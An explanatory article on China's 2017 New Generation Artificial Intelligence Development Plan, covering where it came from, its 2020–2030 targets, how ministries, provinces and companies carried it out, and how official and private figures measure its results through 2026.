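# China's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan and its goals

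## Where the 2017 plan came from and what it says

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, often shortened to AIDP in English-language sources, is China's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The State Council, the country's cabinet, dated it 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. It sets targets in research, industry and regulation for 2020, 2025 and 2030. The 2030 targets are the best known. By then, China's AI should reach a world-leading level, and the country should become the world's primary centre of AI innovation, or one of its major centres, depending on the translation.

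A State Council plan is a statement of priorities, not a budget or a law, which in China only the National People's Congress and its standing committee can pass. The Chinese text, *新一代人工智能发展规划* (State Council, 2017), opens with a one-line notice to all provinces and ministries to implement the plan conscientiously. They then have to turn it into programmes of their own. The instructions in the closing chapter are to divide up the tasks, make a specific body responsible for each, write yearly plans, and adjust them as the technology changes, according to *Full Translation* (2017), the English version by Creemers, Webster and colleagues for the DigiChina project. Li Meng, a vice-minister of science and technology, called the plan a "guiding document" at the launch briefing, according to the transcript published by the State Council Information Office (2017).

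In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), the analyst Matt Sheehan contrasted the plan with China's high-speed rail network. Central officials designed the network, spent around $360 billion on it and relied largely on state-owned firms to build it. For AI, they issued what Sheehan called a "wish list". Mayors and university presidents choose items from it, partly in the hope of promotion, and private companies do most of the technical work. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this approach, in which Beijing signals demand and local governments and private capital respond, to Internet Plus, an earlier programme for digitising traditional industries.

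### Origins

Internet Plus also produced one of China's earliest national AI strategies, in May 2016. The *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, aimed for international parity in technology and industry by 2018 and an AI market on the order of 100 billion yuan. There is strong evidence that it fed into the 2017 plan, which lists it among existing foundations and repeats several of its measures almost unchanged: public pools of AI patents, support for firms expanding abroad, and demonstrations of AI-based public security in selected communities or cities. The 2017 plan moved the target date for parity to 2020. The 2016 document had no section on ethics, AI law or the military, so the State Council must have taken those from elsewhere.

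Much of the research agenda came from Chinese scientists. According to Li, Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major state AI programme in July 2016, and the leadership "quickly adopted" the idea and decided on both a development plan and a large research project. The Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency) and the Chinese Academy of Engineering then drafted the plan with several hundred experts. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, approved it before release.

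Other sources support the ministry's dates, though a ministry has reasons to present its own plan as the scientists' idea. Kewalramani (2018), in *China's Quest for AI Leadership*, records that "AI 2.0", a proposal from the Academy of Engineering, became number sixteen on the government's list of science megaprojects in February 2017. The term had already appeared in *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (2016), in the journal *Engineering*. The scientists were thinking about foreign competition by then, since the paper opens with the roughly 140 AI start-ups that Google, Microsoft and other American technology companies had bought since 2011.

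Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Kewalramani writes that the match "undoubtedly galvanised" Chinese debate about AI, and the timing fits, since the Internet Plus document followed two months later and the academicians' proposal four months later. But the match does not appear in the plan or in the transcript of Li's briefing. Official interest was also older. The May 2016 document implemented a State Council policy from 2015, and intelligent manufacturing had been on the list of "strategic emerging" industries since 2012. AlphaGo probably sped up China's AI policy, but nothing in the official record shows that it changed the policy's direction.

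The Obama administration published three reports on AI in late 2016, including the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan (Kania, *Battlefield Singularity*, 2017). In *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future* (2017), Gregory Allen and Elsa Kania found the Chinese plan "strikingly similar" to these reports in its support for long-term research funding, cooperation between government and private firms, talent development, and measures against job losses and other risks. Their evidence of American influence is the similarity itself, though Li confirmed that the drafters had studied foreign AI plans and the strategies of large foreign companies. Li said the main lesson was how much others valued talent.

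If Li's chronology is right, China decided to write a plan before the American reports came out, so they did not prompt the decision. They were not the source of the measures on funding, standards and training either, because the Internet Plus document already contained those in May 2016. If Chinese officials borrowed from the reports, they most likely did so in the parts that were new in 2017, such as ethics and the effect of automation on workers. This is an inference from timing, and the officials could have reached the same concerns on their own.

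### The three steps

The State Council arranged its goals in three steps. The table follows the Chinese text, with the industry figures in yuan of yearly size.

| | By 2020 | By 2025 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Overall technology and applications in step with the advanced world level | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications at a world-leading level | Theory, technology and applications at a world-leading level overall; the world's main AI innovation centre, or one of them |
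| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion | Over 400 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion | Over 5 trillion | Over 10 trillion |
| Rules | First ethical norms, policies and regulations in some areas | Initial system of laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI safety | More complete system of laws, ethical norms and policies |

Only the industry rows contain numbers, and these are less precise than they look because the State Council did not define the core industry or the related industries. Kewalramani takes the core industry to be general AI technologies and the related industries to be the sectors that apply them. This is sensible, but it leaves open whether a camera maker with face-recognition software, for example, belongs in the first group or the second. Estimates of the industry's size in 2017 that Kewalramani collected run from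 15 billion yuan (Ernst & Young) to 34 billion (the Wuzhen Institute, a Chinese think tank). On those figures, the 2020 target required the industry to grow four- to tenfold in three years. After that, the required growth drops to a little over 20 per cent a year.

The targets for related industries follow a different pattern, growing fivefold from 2020 to 2025 and then only doubling. The plan gives no model or source for any of these figures. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China* later suggested that the plan's drafters might admit that their specific targets "were educated guesses".

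### What the State Council wanted done

The drafters used "new generation" to mean AI that learns from large amounts of data, unlike older systems, whose knowledge people wrote in by hand. Li told reporters that this generation would fall well short of human-level AI, and that experts abroad generally did not expect human-level AI until about 2050. The plan therefore focuses mostly on spreading and improving a technology that already worked in some areas.

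Its research agenda is broad. Five lines of theory have fairly clear applications:

- big-data intelligence, which means getting from data to knowledge and decisions;
- cross-media intelligence, which combines text, images and sound;
- hybrid intelligence, which keeps a person in the loop;
- swarm intelligence, by which Li meant pooling the abilities of many people over the internet;
- autonomous systems, such as driverless vehicles and automated factories.

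The plan also calls for longer-term research in advanced machine learning, brain-inspired computing, and quantum computing for AI. It sets out a "1+N" structure, in which a dedicated megaproject (the "1") would fund basic theory and shared technology, and existing state research programmes (the "N") would be organised around it.

The plan's strongest language is about talent, which it describes as of the "utmost importance" among all its tasks. The State Council wanted AI degree courses, AI institutes at selected universities and more places for master's and doctoral students. It also wanted to recruit scientists from abroad, partly through the existing Thousand Talents programme. Li explained to China Daily that a "severe lack of AI professionals" was the biggest gap between China and the leaders (Zhang, 2017, *Push for AI to strengthen global links*).

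For industry, the plan lists new products to develop (robots, self-driving vehicles, virtual reality and wearable devices) and old sectors to upgrade, from factories and logistics to fisheries. Companies would choose the technical routes under a principle the plan calls "market-dominant". Its infrastructure goals cover 5G mobile networks, public databases, supercomputing centres and a smarter electricity grid.

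The chapter on society combines welfare and control. It covers AI teaching assistants, hospital diagnosis and care for the elderly, as well as courts that use AI to analyse evidence and police systems built on video analysis and biometric identification. Elsewhere, the plan says that AI could track the public's "group cognition and psychological changes" and would be irreplaceable in keeping society stable.

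One section of the plan covers military use. Under the policy of military-civil integration, research institutes, universities, companies and defence firms would share platforms and transfer technology between the civilian and military sectors. AI would support command decisions, equipment and war-gaming, which Creemers and colleagues translate as "military deduction". Within days of the plan's release, Kania (2017), in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan*, drew attention to this section and to the plan's encouragement of Chinese firms to buy or invest in AI companies abroad. The combination matters to other governments because a civilian firm's foreign acquisition could end up serving China's armed forces.

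The plan claims that China ranked second in the world for research papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition. It also admits that China lacked major original results, was far behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far less top talent than it needed. A list of applications helps least with these weaknesses, because a city can't produce original theory by running a pilot project.

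The funding section is the vaguest in the plan. It gives no total, no yearly amount and no split between central and local government. The State Council promised more public money in general terms, pointed to existing government investment funds, and relied on venture capital, stock markets and public-private partnerships for much of the rest. The DigiChina translation makes one measure for raising private money look like a building programme. The State Council encourages leading companies to set up commercial AI development funds (基金), but the translation mistakenly has "bases" instead of "funds".

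### The world's primary centre, or one of several

The plan's goal for 2030 is "成为世界主要人工智能创新中心". Creemers and colleagues translate this as becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center", and most American commentary has used that wording since. Chinese outlets writing in English mostly used weaker wording. China Daily's *Artificial intelligence plan*, from 25 July 2017, has "one of the major artificial intelligence innovation centers globally". Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017) has "a major center for AI innovation", and the State Council's *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), the government's own English summary, has "a global innovation center". However, Wang (2017) wrote "the world's premier" in *China aims to build leading AI industry by 2030*, for the state broadcaster CGTN.

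The Chinese allows both readings. It has no articles and does not mark the plural on a noun like this one, and the adjective *zhuyao* (主要) can mean "main" or "major". The plan uses it in both senses. Near the beginning, the same two words, 世界主要, come before "developed countries", and the DigiChina translators used the plural, "the world's major developed countries". In the 2025 step, AI is to become the *zhuyao* force behind industrial upgrading, which they translated as "the main driving force". The plan does not use "the most important" or "the first", either of which would have ruled out sharing the top position.

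Judging the plan depends heavily on whether China is to be the primary centre or one of the major centres. The first goal requires it to overtake the United States and every other country by 2030, while the second requires a secure place in a small leading group. Li told the July 2017 briefing that China already belonged to the world's "first tier", so by the government's own account China had nearly met the weaker goal when the plan was published.

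The rest of the sentence narrows the difference somewhat. It requires Chinese theory, technology and applications to reach a world-leading level "overall" (总体), a qualifier that DigiChina omits and China Justice Observer (2017) translates as "generally". Several countries can be at a world-leading level at once, and "overall" allows for weaknesses in some areas, such as chips. But another 2030 goal is to occupy the "commanding heights" of AI technology, which is hard to reconcile with a modest place among the leading countries.

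The weaker translation fits the grammar at least as well, and more official English texts support it. But the government had a reason to sound unthreatening abroad, so those texts are not neutral evidence. When asked at the briefing about America's dominant position, Li said the plan was not meant to challenge any country.

### Three early readings

Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017) translated the plan but disagreed about it, and they published three separate assessments in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* within two weeks of the plan's release.

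Rogier Creemers, of the Leiden Asia Centre, placed the plan in the tradition of central planning, in which the leadership identifies one fundamental tension in society and derives smaller problems from it. At that time the tension was the gap between people's material needs and the country's productivity. AI is then a tool for many of the smaller problems at once, from health costs to city traffic. Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" but "a Santa's list of desiderata", because it lacked a single clear objective and contained little on how to achieve its many goals. He thought some phrases were there only to keep rival departments happy. But drafting such a document takes political capital, and he expected considerable resources to follow.

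Paul Triolo, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, and Graham Webster, of Yale Law School, considered who would gain from the plan and saw the influence of a "waning" Ministry of Science and Technology. The ministry had tied AI to nearly every other programme it ran and would house the office in charge of implementation. Triolo and Webster doubted that state scientists could lead a field in which private companies held the data and could pay for the best people. They thought China would probably be among the leaders in several applications by 2030, but perhaps not because of a government plan. They were impressed by the plan's attention to law, ethics and safety, which they called "an uncommonly foresighted approach" for a document about growth.

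Elsa Kania took the plan's stated ambition seriously. She described the plan as an extensive and detailed programme to make China an original innovator, with military and economic aims, and thought China might lead the coming AI revolution, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She listed the same weaknesses that the drafters had admitted, and thought China could use foreign technology and talent while it built up its own.

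These readings partly overlap, since a ministry can seek influence through a programme that is also serious. They disagree mainly over whether so much detail amounts to a strategy. The plan's text supports Creemers on this point, because it lists hundreds of items with almost no ranking among them. Kania's "significant funding" was a forecast, since the plan gives no sum. Triolo and Webster's account of the ministry's role fits both the implementation chapter and the launch briefing, where all three officials who answered questions came from that ministry.

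Six months later, Sheehan replied to Creemers in MacroPolo that a list without a method could still work if others supplied the method. He argued that subsidies and public purchasing suited the industry targets well because they speed up the sale of products whose technology already works. He was less sure about the scientific targets, because deep learning, the last great advance in the field, had come from a handful of researchers working in an area that almost everyone else had ignored.

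## Putting the plan into practice, 2017 to 2020

The State Council had told every ministry and province to create its own programmes to carry out the plan. In autumn 2017 it set up an office in the Ministry of Science and Technology to coordinate the work with 15 other agencies, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). The ministry is fairly small, but it controlled most of the central government's research funding. The National Development and Reform Commission had as much influence because it could quickly give grants to AI companies at its own discretion.

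The armed forces took part from the start. In The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances*, Elsa Kania writes that the participants included two departments of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's military, and the office in charge of military-civil fusion.

In November the ministry appointed a 27-member advisory committee chaired by Pan Yunhe of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who had led research on AI strategy before the drafting began. CSET's *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee* lists the members. Most were academics, but five came from companies (Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, the speech-recognition firm iFlytek and the chip start-up Horizon Robotics), so some of the people advising the ministry on the plan stood to gain from it.

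The ministry also had to set up the plan's "1+N" research structure, a new AI megaproject surrounded by existing programmes. The ministry's Qin Yong told the launch briefing that these programmes included big data, cloud computing, robots, quantum computing and brain science, according to the State Council Information Office transcript. Li Meng added that local governments, companies and venture capital would help pay for the megaproject. The state would do the "core, major and forward-looking" work and leave the rest to companies.

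A proposed call for projects, *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, shows the kind of research the ministry wanted. One topic is new neural networks modelled on brain circuits. A team would have to build a model with around a million neurons or more, cut the labelled data it needed by an order of magnitude, and release its data, models and code. This basic research addresses the weakness in original theory that the State Council had admitted in 2017.

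The plan had called for one AI megaproject. About three months later, in October 2017, the National Development and Reform Commission announced a second, separate from the ministry's, for chips, cloud services and open-source platforms.

### Targets for products and plans for universities

In December 2017, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published its action plan for 2018–2020. It covers eight groups of products, from drones to smart televisions, and sets far more numerical targets than the State Council's plan. The table gives four of these targets, as they appear in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018).

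| Product | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Chinese speech recognition | 96% average accuracy across settings; over 92% at a distance of five metres |
| Translation between Chinese and English | Over 85% accuracy in both directions |
| Diagnosis from medical images | Over 95% of common diseases of six kinds detected; under 1% false negatives and under 5% false positives |
| Face recognition in complex moving scenes | Over 97% of faces detected; over 90% correctly recognised |

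It is unclear whether anyone systematically checked these targets in 2020. Most would have been hard to check, because the action plan doesn't specify which recordings, texts or scans to test on. A speech recogniser can reach 96 per cent in a quiet office and score much lower on a noisy street, and translation accuracy has no single definition. The medical target seems inconsistent, since a system that misses under 1 per cent of cases detects over 99 per cent of them. The 95 per cent may refer to how many diseases the system covers. The ministry evidently knew it lacked a way to measure progress, because the plan also calls for standard test datasets and an evaluation system.

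The hardware targets are clearer. A chip for cloud computing was to perform 128 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, with an efficiency of more than one trillion per watt, and any buyer with a test bench could check both figures.

In April 2018 the Ministry of Education issued a plan for universities to train more AI specialists and do more basic research, which CSET translated as *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. Li had said at the launch briefing that the country had few advanced laboratories and that AI was not yet a "first-level discipline", a top category in China's official list of degree subjects. Students who started a four-year AI degree in autumn 2018 would graduate in 2022, too late to help meet the 2020 targets.

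### The platform companies

In November 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology assigned autonomous vehicles to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba Cloud, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. In 2018 it added SenseTime, a face-recognition start-up, for "intelligent vision", as reported in South China Morning Post's *Made in China 2025*. Ten more companies followed at a conference in Shanghai on 29 August 2019. They included Huawei for basic software and hardware, Xiaomi for smart homes and JD.com for supply chains, according to China Daily's *Top 10 open innovation platforms for next generation AI* (2019).

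Each company was to build an "open innovation platform", a collection of tools, models and test data that smaller firms could use to develop products. The ministry set out the terms in August 2019, and they are available in English as CSET's *Guidance on National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Open Innovation Platform Construction Work*. A company had to:

- provide most of the money, staff and infrastructure itself;
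- open its services to outside developers;
- report every year to the ministry through the provincial authorities;
- follow the national AI governance principles of 2019.

In return, it received a national title, could expect "supportive policies" from its province, and could charge for some of its technology. The ministry promised support but did not specify an amount.

Under the rules, the ministry can close a platform only if the company can no longer do the job or the platform has a "negative effect on society". CSET writes in its introduction that the ministry could close one at any time and for any reason, which may be nearly true in practice because the second ground is so vague.

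The ministry wanted, in principle, one platform for each sub-field, but some of the platforms overlapped. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, list all 15 companies with their fields. Four of them (SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and Hikvision) worked on images or video, under labels such as "visual computing" and "visual perception". An Hui, of a think tank under the industry ministry, warned in 2018 that companies were duplicating each other's work. The platforms seem to have done more to reward strong companies than to divide the work among them.

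The idea may also have come from Baidu, whose chief executive, Robin Li, proposed a state-funded "China Brain" project in 2015 and asked the government to support firms in building open AI platforms. New America's analysts pointed out that none of the first four assignments was a new initiative, though officials "appear keen to take credit for them".

### Pilot zones and the selection problem

The ministry's arrangement with cities was similar. In a pilot zone, a city would demonstrate AI technology, test policies and run "social experiments" that other places could copy. Beijing became the first zone, and Shanghai became the second in May 2019. That August the ministry published its rules, with a goal of about 20 zones by 2023. It had named 11 by March 2020, according to CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone*. Cheng and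 Lim report 17 by December 2021.

A zone could let companies try products before national rules existed, but places without the title could do this too. In 2017 officials in Shaanxi province let JD.com test delivery drones throughout the province, ahead of national approval. The next year the national aviation regulator put the company in charge of an official drone-logistics pilot there, approving what the province and the company had already started.

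The zones' effect is hard to measure because the ministry put them in cities that already had top universities, national laboratories and leading technology companies. It kept this policy when it revised the rules in September 2020, as CSET notes. Beijing and Shanghai, for example, would probably have produced more AI patents than a city without a zone even if they had not been chosen. Comparing the growth of each city's AI sector instead of its size helps only partly, because officials may have picked cities where AI was already growing fast.

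Because the ministry named the zones in batches, a better test would compare a city chosen in 2019 with a similar one chosen in 2021, after checking that the two had grown at the same rate before 2019. Even then, the zones' effect would be hard to isolate, because most zone cities also had their own AI funds and subsidies, and several had platform companies.

### What provinces and cities did

Local governments mattered because they accounted for much of China's public spending on science and technology. Their share rose from 48 per cent in 2007–2011 to 59 per cent in 2015–2016, according to Nesta, a British innovation foundation. Nesta counted at least 30 AI policies from more than 20 provinces by the end of 2018.

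Provinces offered similar tax breaks, cheap rents and subsidies to the same companies and engineers. Hangzhou set up a 10-billion-yuan fund for an AI park. A development zone in Wuhan set aside 200 million yuan a year, partly to recruit talent. Beijing announced a 13.8-billion-yuan park for up to 400 companies, though New America's analysts expected firms to prefer districts that already had AI companies.

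Combined local targets soon exceeded the national one. Zeng (2020), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, added up the 2020 core AI industry targets of 11 provinces and cities to 344 billion yuan, against a national target of 150 billion. Shanghai alone had promised 100 billion. Nesta's total is 429 billion. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, give 432 billion, including 112 billion for Beijing that they calculated backward from a later year's target. Without Beijing, their total is still more than double the national target. The provinces did not all count the same things, so these totals are better evidence of ambition than of expected output.

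Beijing's city government took on original research, the plan's weakest area. In November 2018 the city and the Ministry of Science and Technology announced the Zhiyuan Action Plan and founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its backers included Peking and Tsinghua universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Baidu, ByteDance and Xiaomi. The academy was to give researchers funding and access to government data, and to bring universities and companies into joint laboratories.

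The academy's main programme was a plan to support 300 leading AI researchers over three years, each with a generous stipend and the freedom to choose any topic not on an unpublished list of exclusions. DigiChina's *AI Politics Is Local* (2020) reports that it had chosen 65 by January 2020, only four of whom worked in the private sector. Funding researchers rather than subsidising products is a reasonable way to look for ideas that no ministry could have ordered. But the city published no major document on the Zhiyuan plan and set no specific goals for it, so DigiChina's analysts concluded that it would be difficult to tell whether it had worked.

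Beijing's city government was also slow to write the kind of plan the central government had asked for. The first long-term AI plan Khanal and colleagues found from the city that cited the national one dates from May 2023, almost six years after the national plan. Guangxi, a poorer region on the border with Vietnam, had one within nine months. It also issued more AI policies than Beijing did, so the number of policies is clearly a bad measure of AI strength.

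### Did the central government command China's AI rise?

Many foreign analysts thought the central government could direct resources toward its chosen goals. Ives and Holzmann, whom Zeng quotes, wrote in 2018 that China's top-down approach puts huge sums of money and large numbers of workers behind a goal, and accepts that some of this may be wasted. The best argument for this view is that local officials have a career incentive to follow national priorities. The Communist Party judges them partly on economic growth and on how well they serve these priorities, which Cheng and Lim explain have included AI under Xi Jinping. A mayor who wants promotion therefore has a reason to open an AI park even without an order to do so.

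Drawing on Chinese policy documents, industry reports and interviews in China, Zeng argues that the process ran mostly from the bottom up. Fourteen provinces had issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the national plan. After it was published in July 2017, some of them relabelled old plans as responses to it in order to qualify for central support. In Zeng's account, the State Council raised existing local projects to national level, and provinces, ministries and companies then competed for the money. Zeng also cites a Deloitte report that "90% or even 99%" of China's AI companies were fake, some of them set up to collect subsidies. Such figures are weak evidence without an agreed definition of an AI company.

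The timing is good evidence that the 2017 plan did not start the local boom, but weaker evidence that the central government had no part in it. Zeng's main example, Guangdong's plan for intelligent manufacturing, dates from February 2016. The State Council had issued Made in China 2025, its national programme for advanced manufacturing, nine months earlier, so Guangdong may have been following that policy.

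Khanal and colleagues collected 580 provincial AI documents from 2017 to 2022 and compared the language of the main ones with the State Council's national plan. The national plan mentions national security eight times, while all the provincial plans together mention it four times. Anhui's plan gives competition from other Chinese provinces as a main reason for acting. The researchers infer that provinces wanted growth and cared little about rivalry with the United States. This is convincing about motives, but it doesn't count much against central direction, because provinces do not run foreign policy and a government can get what it wants from people who have other reasons for doing it.

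The same authors used a method called fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis to look for combinations of conditions, such as strong companies or political connections, that went with a fast or extensive response. Their results on speed need caution because they count 623 days from the national plan to Anhui's plan, which they date to 28 July 2020. The actual gap is 1,116 days, and Anhui is one of only four provinces behind their finding on what made some provinces respond faster.

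Cheng and Lim studied the state as an investor, regulator and buyer, at central and local level. They used company constitutions, annual reports, procurement contracts and a few interviews. Ten of the 15 platform companies had no state shareholding in December 2024, and the average state shareholding was 6.17 per cent. The state had other means of influence, including board seats, founders who belonged to national political bodies, and "golden shares", which are tiny stakes with special voting rights. Those stakes were often in subsidiaries, so they may not appear in a table of parent companies.

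Governments kept more control as buyers than many accounts suggest. Earlier researchers had argued that police contracts helped AI firms by giving them surveillance data, but Cheng and Lim found a railway police contract that required Yitu, a face-recognition company, to hand over its custom source code and delete all the data. A cloud contract between Huawei and Sichuan's government had similar terms. These contracts show only what the companies were allowed to do, and Cheng and Lim accept that data could also have been shared informally.

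The central government clearly had influence through promotions, titles and research grants, but it did not fully control how the plan was carried out. It did not divide its 150-billion-yuan target among the provinces, and 11 of them promised more than twice that amount. It also did not sustain financing for the industry, and the plan relied on private investors for much of its funding. According to figures that Zeng cites, total financing for China's AI industry fell from 148 billion yuan in 2018 to 97 billion in 2019.

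## Industry and technology targets against results, 2020 to 2026

Financing for China's AI companies fell in 2019, but by the official count the core AI industry still reached almost double its 2020 target of 150 billion yuan. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, put the industry at about $43.4 billion in 2020, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry scale exceeds 40 bln USD in 2020* (2021). That is 280 to 300 billion yuan, depending on the exchange rate.

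In June 2022 Xiao Yaqing, then industry minister, said China's core AI industry had passed 400 billion yuan, the target for 2025 (Global Times, *Value of China's core AI industry surpasses 400 bln yuan*, 2022). In February 2023 a ministry official put it at over 500 billion yuan (Global Times, *Nation's AI revenues reaching $71.8 billion last year*, 2023). In March 2026 the minister, Li Lecheng, said it was worth over 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (Xinhua, *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025*, 2026). By that figure, China reached its 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan five years early.

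Private estimates were much lower. iiMedia Research's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* gives a figure of just over 51 billion yuan for 2019, so the industry would have had to triple in a year to meet the 2020 target. iResearch's *2021年中国人工智能产业研究报告（Ⅳ）* (2022) gives nearly 200 billion yuan for 2021, about half of what the minister announced a few months later. If iResearch was right, China met the 2020 target on time or about a year late.

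### What counts as the core industry

Official figures for the size of China's core AI industry in 2024 differ, and each implies a different growth rate for 2025. In March 2025 the magazine Xinmin Weekly (2025) put the industry at nearly 600 billion yuan at the end of 2024. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) put the capital's share at nearly 350 billion, half of the national total, which implies about 700 billion nationally. The body that compiles China's official internet statistics also gave over 700 billion, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025). CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) gives over 900 billion.

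| Size in 2024 (yuan) | Source | Growth needed to reach 1.2 trillion in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 600 billion | Xinmin Weekly | About 100% |
| About 700 billion | Beijing Municipal Government; People's Posts and Telecommunications News | About 71% |
| Over 900 billion | CAICT | About 33% |

The lowest figure, from Xinmin Weekly, may be the 2023 figure quoted a year late. The internet statistics body reported growth of over 20 per cent a year, and at that rate the 500 billion of 2022 becomes 600 billion in 2023 and 720 billion in 2024.

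CAICT's figure is harder to reconcile with the others. CAICT reported growth of 24 per cent in 2024, which implies about 730 billion yuan for 2023, more than the other sources give for 2024. Its whole series is therefore higher, so extra sales in 2024 can't explain the gap. Neither CAICT nor the ministry appears to have published a revision that accounts for the difference, though CAICT may be using a wider definition.

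The definition of the AI industry matters most for applications, the largest part of CAICT's 2024 total. According to TechNode (2025), applications contributed 566.5 billion yuan, infrastructure 309.9 billion, and models and software frameworks 31.5 billion, with AI phones, computers and connected cars driving growth in applications. The industry ministry's standards guide, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), also treats applications as part of the AI industry. The boundary was less clear in 2017. Jeffrey Ding of Oxford University called it "fuzzy" in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018) and noted that some government plans separated core AI from smart vehicles, wearables and robots.

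The two layers other than applications made up 45 per cent of the industry in 2025, according to CAICT figures in Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). That is roughly 540 to 580 billion yuan, above the 2025 target but far below the 2030 target.

Applications are also the easiest part to inflate. In May 2026 the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), another institute under the ministry, complained that companies were stretching and misusing the term "AI terminal" for phones, computers and glasses (Huanqiu, 2026). CAICT's figures are for revenue, so they may count a chip twice, once when a phone maker buys it and again in the price of the phone. Official statistics for the wider digital economy avoid this double counting by using value added (National Bureau of Statistics of China, *Value Added of China's Core Industries of the Digital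 Economy*, 2025).

CCID put the "AI core sector" at 4.77 trillion yuan in 2025, according to *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030* (Ma, 2026). That is four times the minister's figure, but the article uses "AI core sector" interchangeably with "core industries for smart economy", which is probably a much wider category.

Government statisticians are still working out which firms to count as part of the AI industry. Zhu, Geng and He (2026), in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, propose including every firm in certain industries, then searching other firms' business descriptions for 110 keywords and asking government departments to confirm the matches. The departments' check is important because keywords such as "blockchain" and "database" can also match firms outside AI. In the one region they tested, revenue grew by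 11.6 per cent in 2024, less than half of CAICT's national rate, and profits fell. CAICT has meanwhile led the drafting of two standards to define the sector and identify AI companies.

The 2025 target was still met, since even the count without applications exceeds 400 billion yuan. The 2030 target of 1 trillion yuan was met early only if applications are included. Without them, the industry would need to grow by about 12 per cent a year to reach it by 2030, which looks easy given recent growth. The industry's apparent doubling in 2025 comes from comparing figures from different series. CAICT put growth at 40 per cent, and applying its growth rates for the three layers to its 2024 figures gives a consistent total of about 1.27 trillion yuan.

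### Related industries and missing evaluations

The plan's targets for related industries are harder to check, because the government doesn't appear to have published a result for 2020 or 2025. In March 2026 Zheng Shanjie, head of the National Development and Reform Commission, forecast that AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). His forecast repeats the plan's 2030 target but doesn't measure progress toward it. If CCID's figure of 4.77 trillion yuan covers something like the related industries, China narrowly missed the 2025 target of 5 trillion, but CCID doesn't describe the figure that way.

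The State Council ordered yearly and mid-term evaluations of the plan, but none appears to be public. Researchers at a Chinese institute for AI strategy have published reports on the industry, but these are not government audits of the plan. Claims that the industry targets were met therefore rely on announcements by the ministry responsible for the industry and by the ministry's own institutes.

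### How close China is to the United States

The technology targets are not numerical. They rise from "in step" in 2020 to world-leading in some areas in 2025 and overall in 2030. Ding's AI Potential Index from March 2018 provides a baseline by estimating each country's share of the world's AI capabilities from its chips, data, research and commercial sector. China scored 17 and the United States 33. China was ahead only in data, which would have needed over four times the weight of each other factor for the two countries' scores to be equal. Ding called the index a first estimate and relied more on the relative sizes of the scores than on their exact values.

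China probably missed the 2020 target in large AI models. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said China was two to three years behind the United States before the start-up DeepSeek emerged, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But the plan's drafters in 2017 were thinking more about speech and image recognition, where they believed China already led.

The case that China met its 2025 target is stronger. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model, which cost less than comparable American models. CAICT reports that GRPO, a training method from DeepSeek, had become the most widely used algorithm for reinforcement learning in large models. GRPO has a model produce several answers to the same question and rewards those that score above the group's average. Other developers' use of a Chinese training method is evidence of original work. Li Lecheng also said that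 China ranked first in downloads of open-source models over the past year, but downloads measure popularity, and free models have an advantage there.

Estimates of the gap in 2026 vary widely. China Daily reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 15 per cent early in the year, 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Zhang thought China was two to three months behind. Most experts who spoke to Axios put the gap at about half a year, according to *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

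These estimates can all be right because a percentage gap compares scores on the same day, while a lag measures how long ago the leader had the follower's current score. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on an index and the best Chinese model scores 97. If the American score rose by six points over the past six months, China is about three months behind. If it rose by three points, the same gap means a lag of about six months. An average over many tests can also hide a larger difference on the hardest tests, because every good model does well on the easy ones.

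Rankings change even faster. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, but was ninth by mid-September after new American releases. When many models have similar scores, a fall of six places can reflect a small difference in score.

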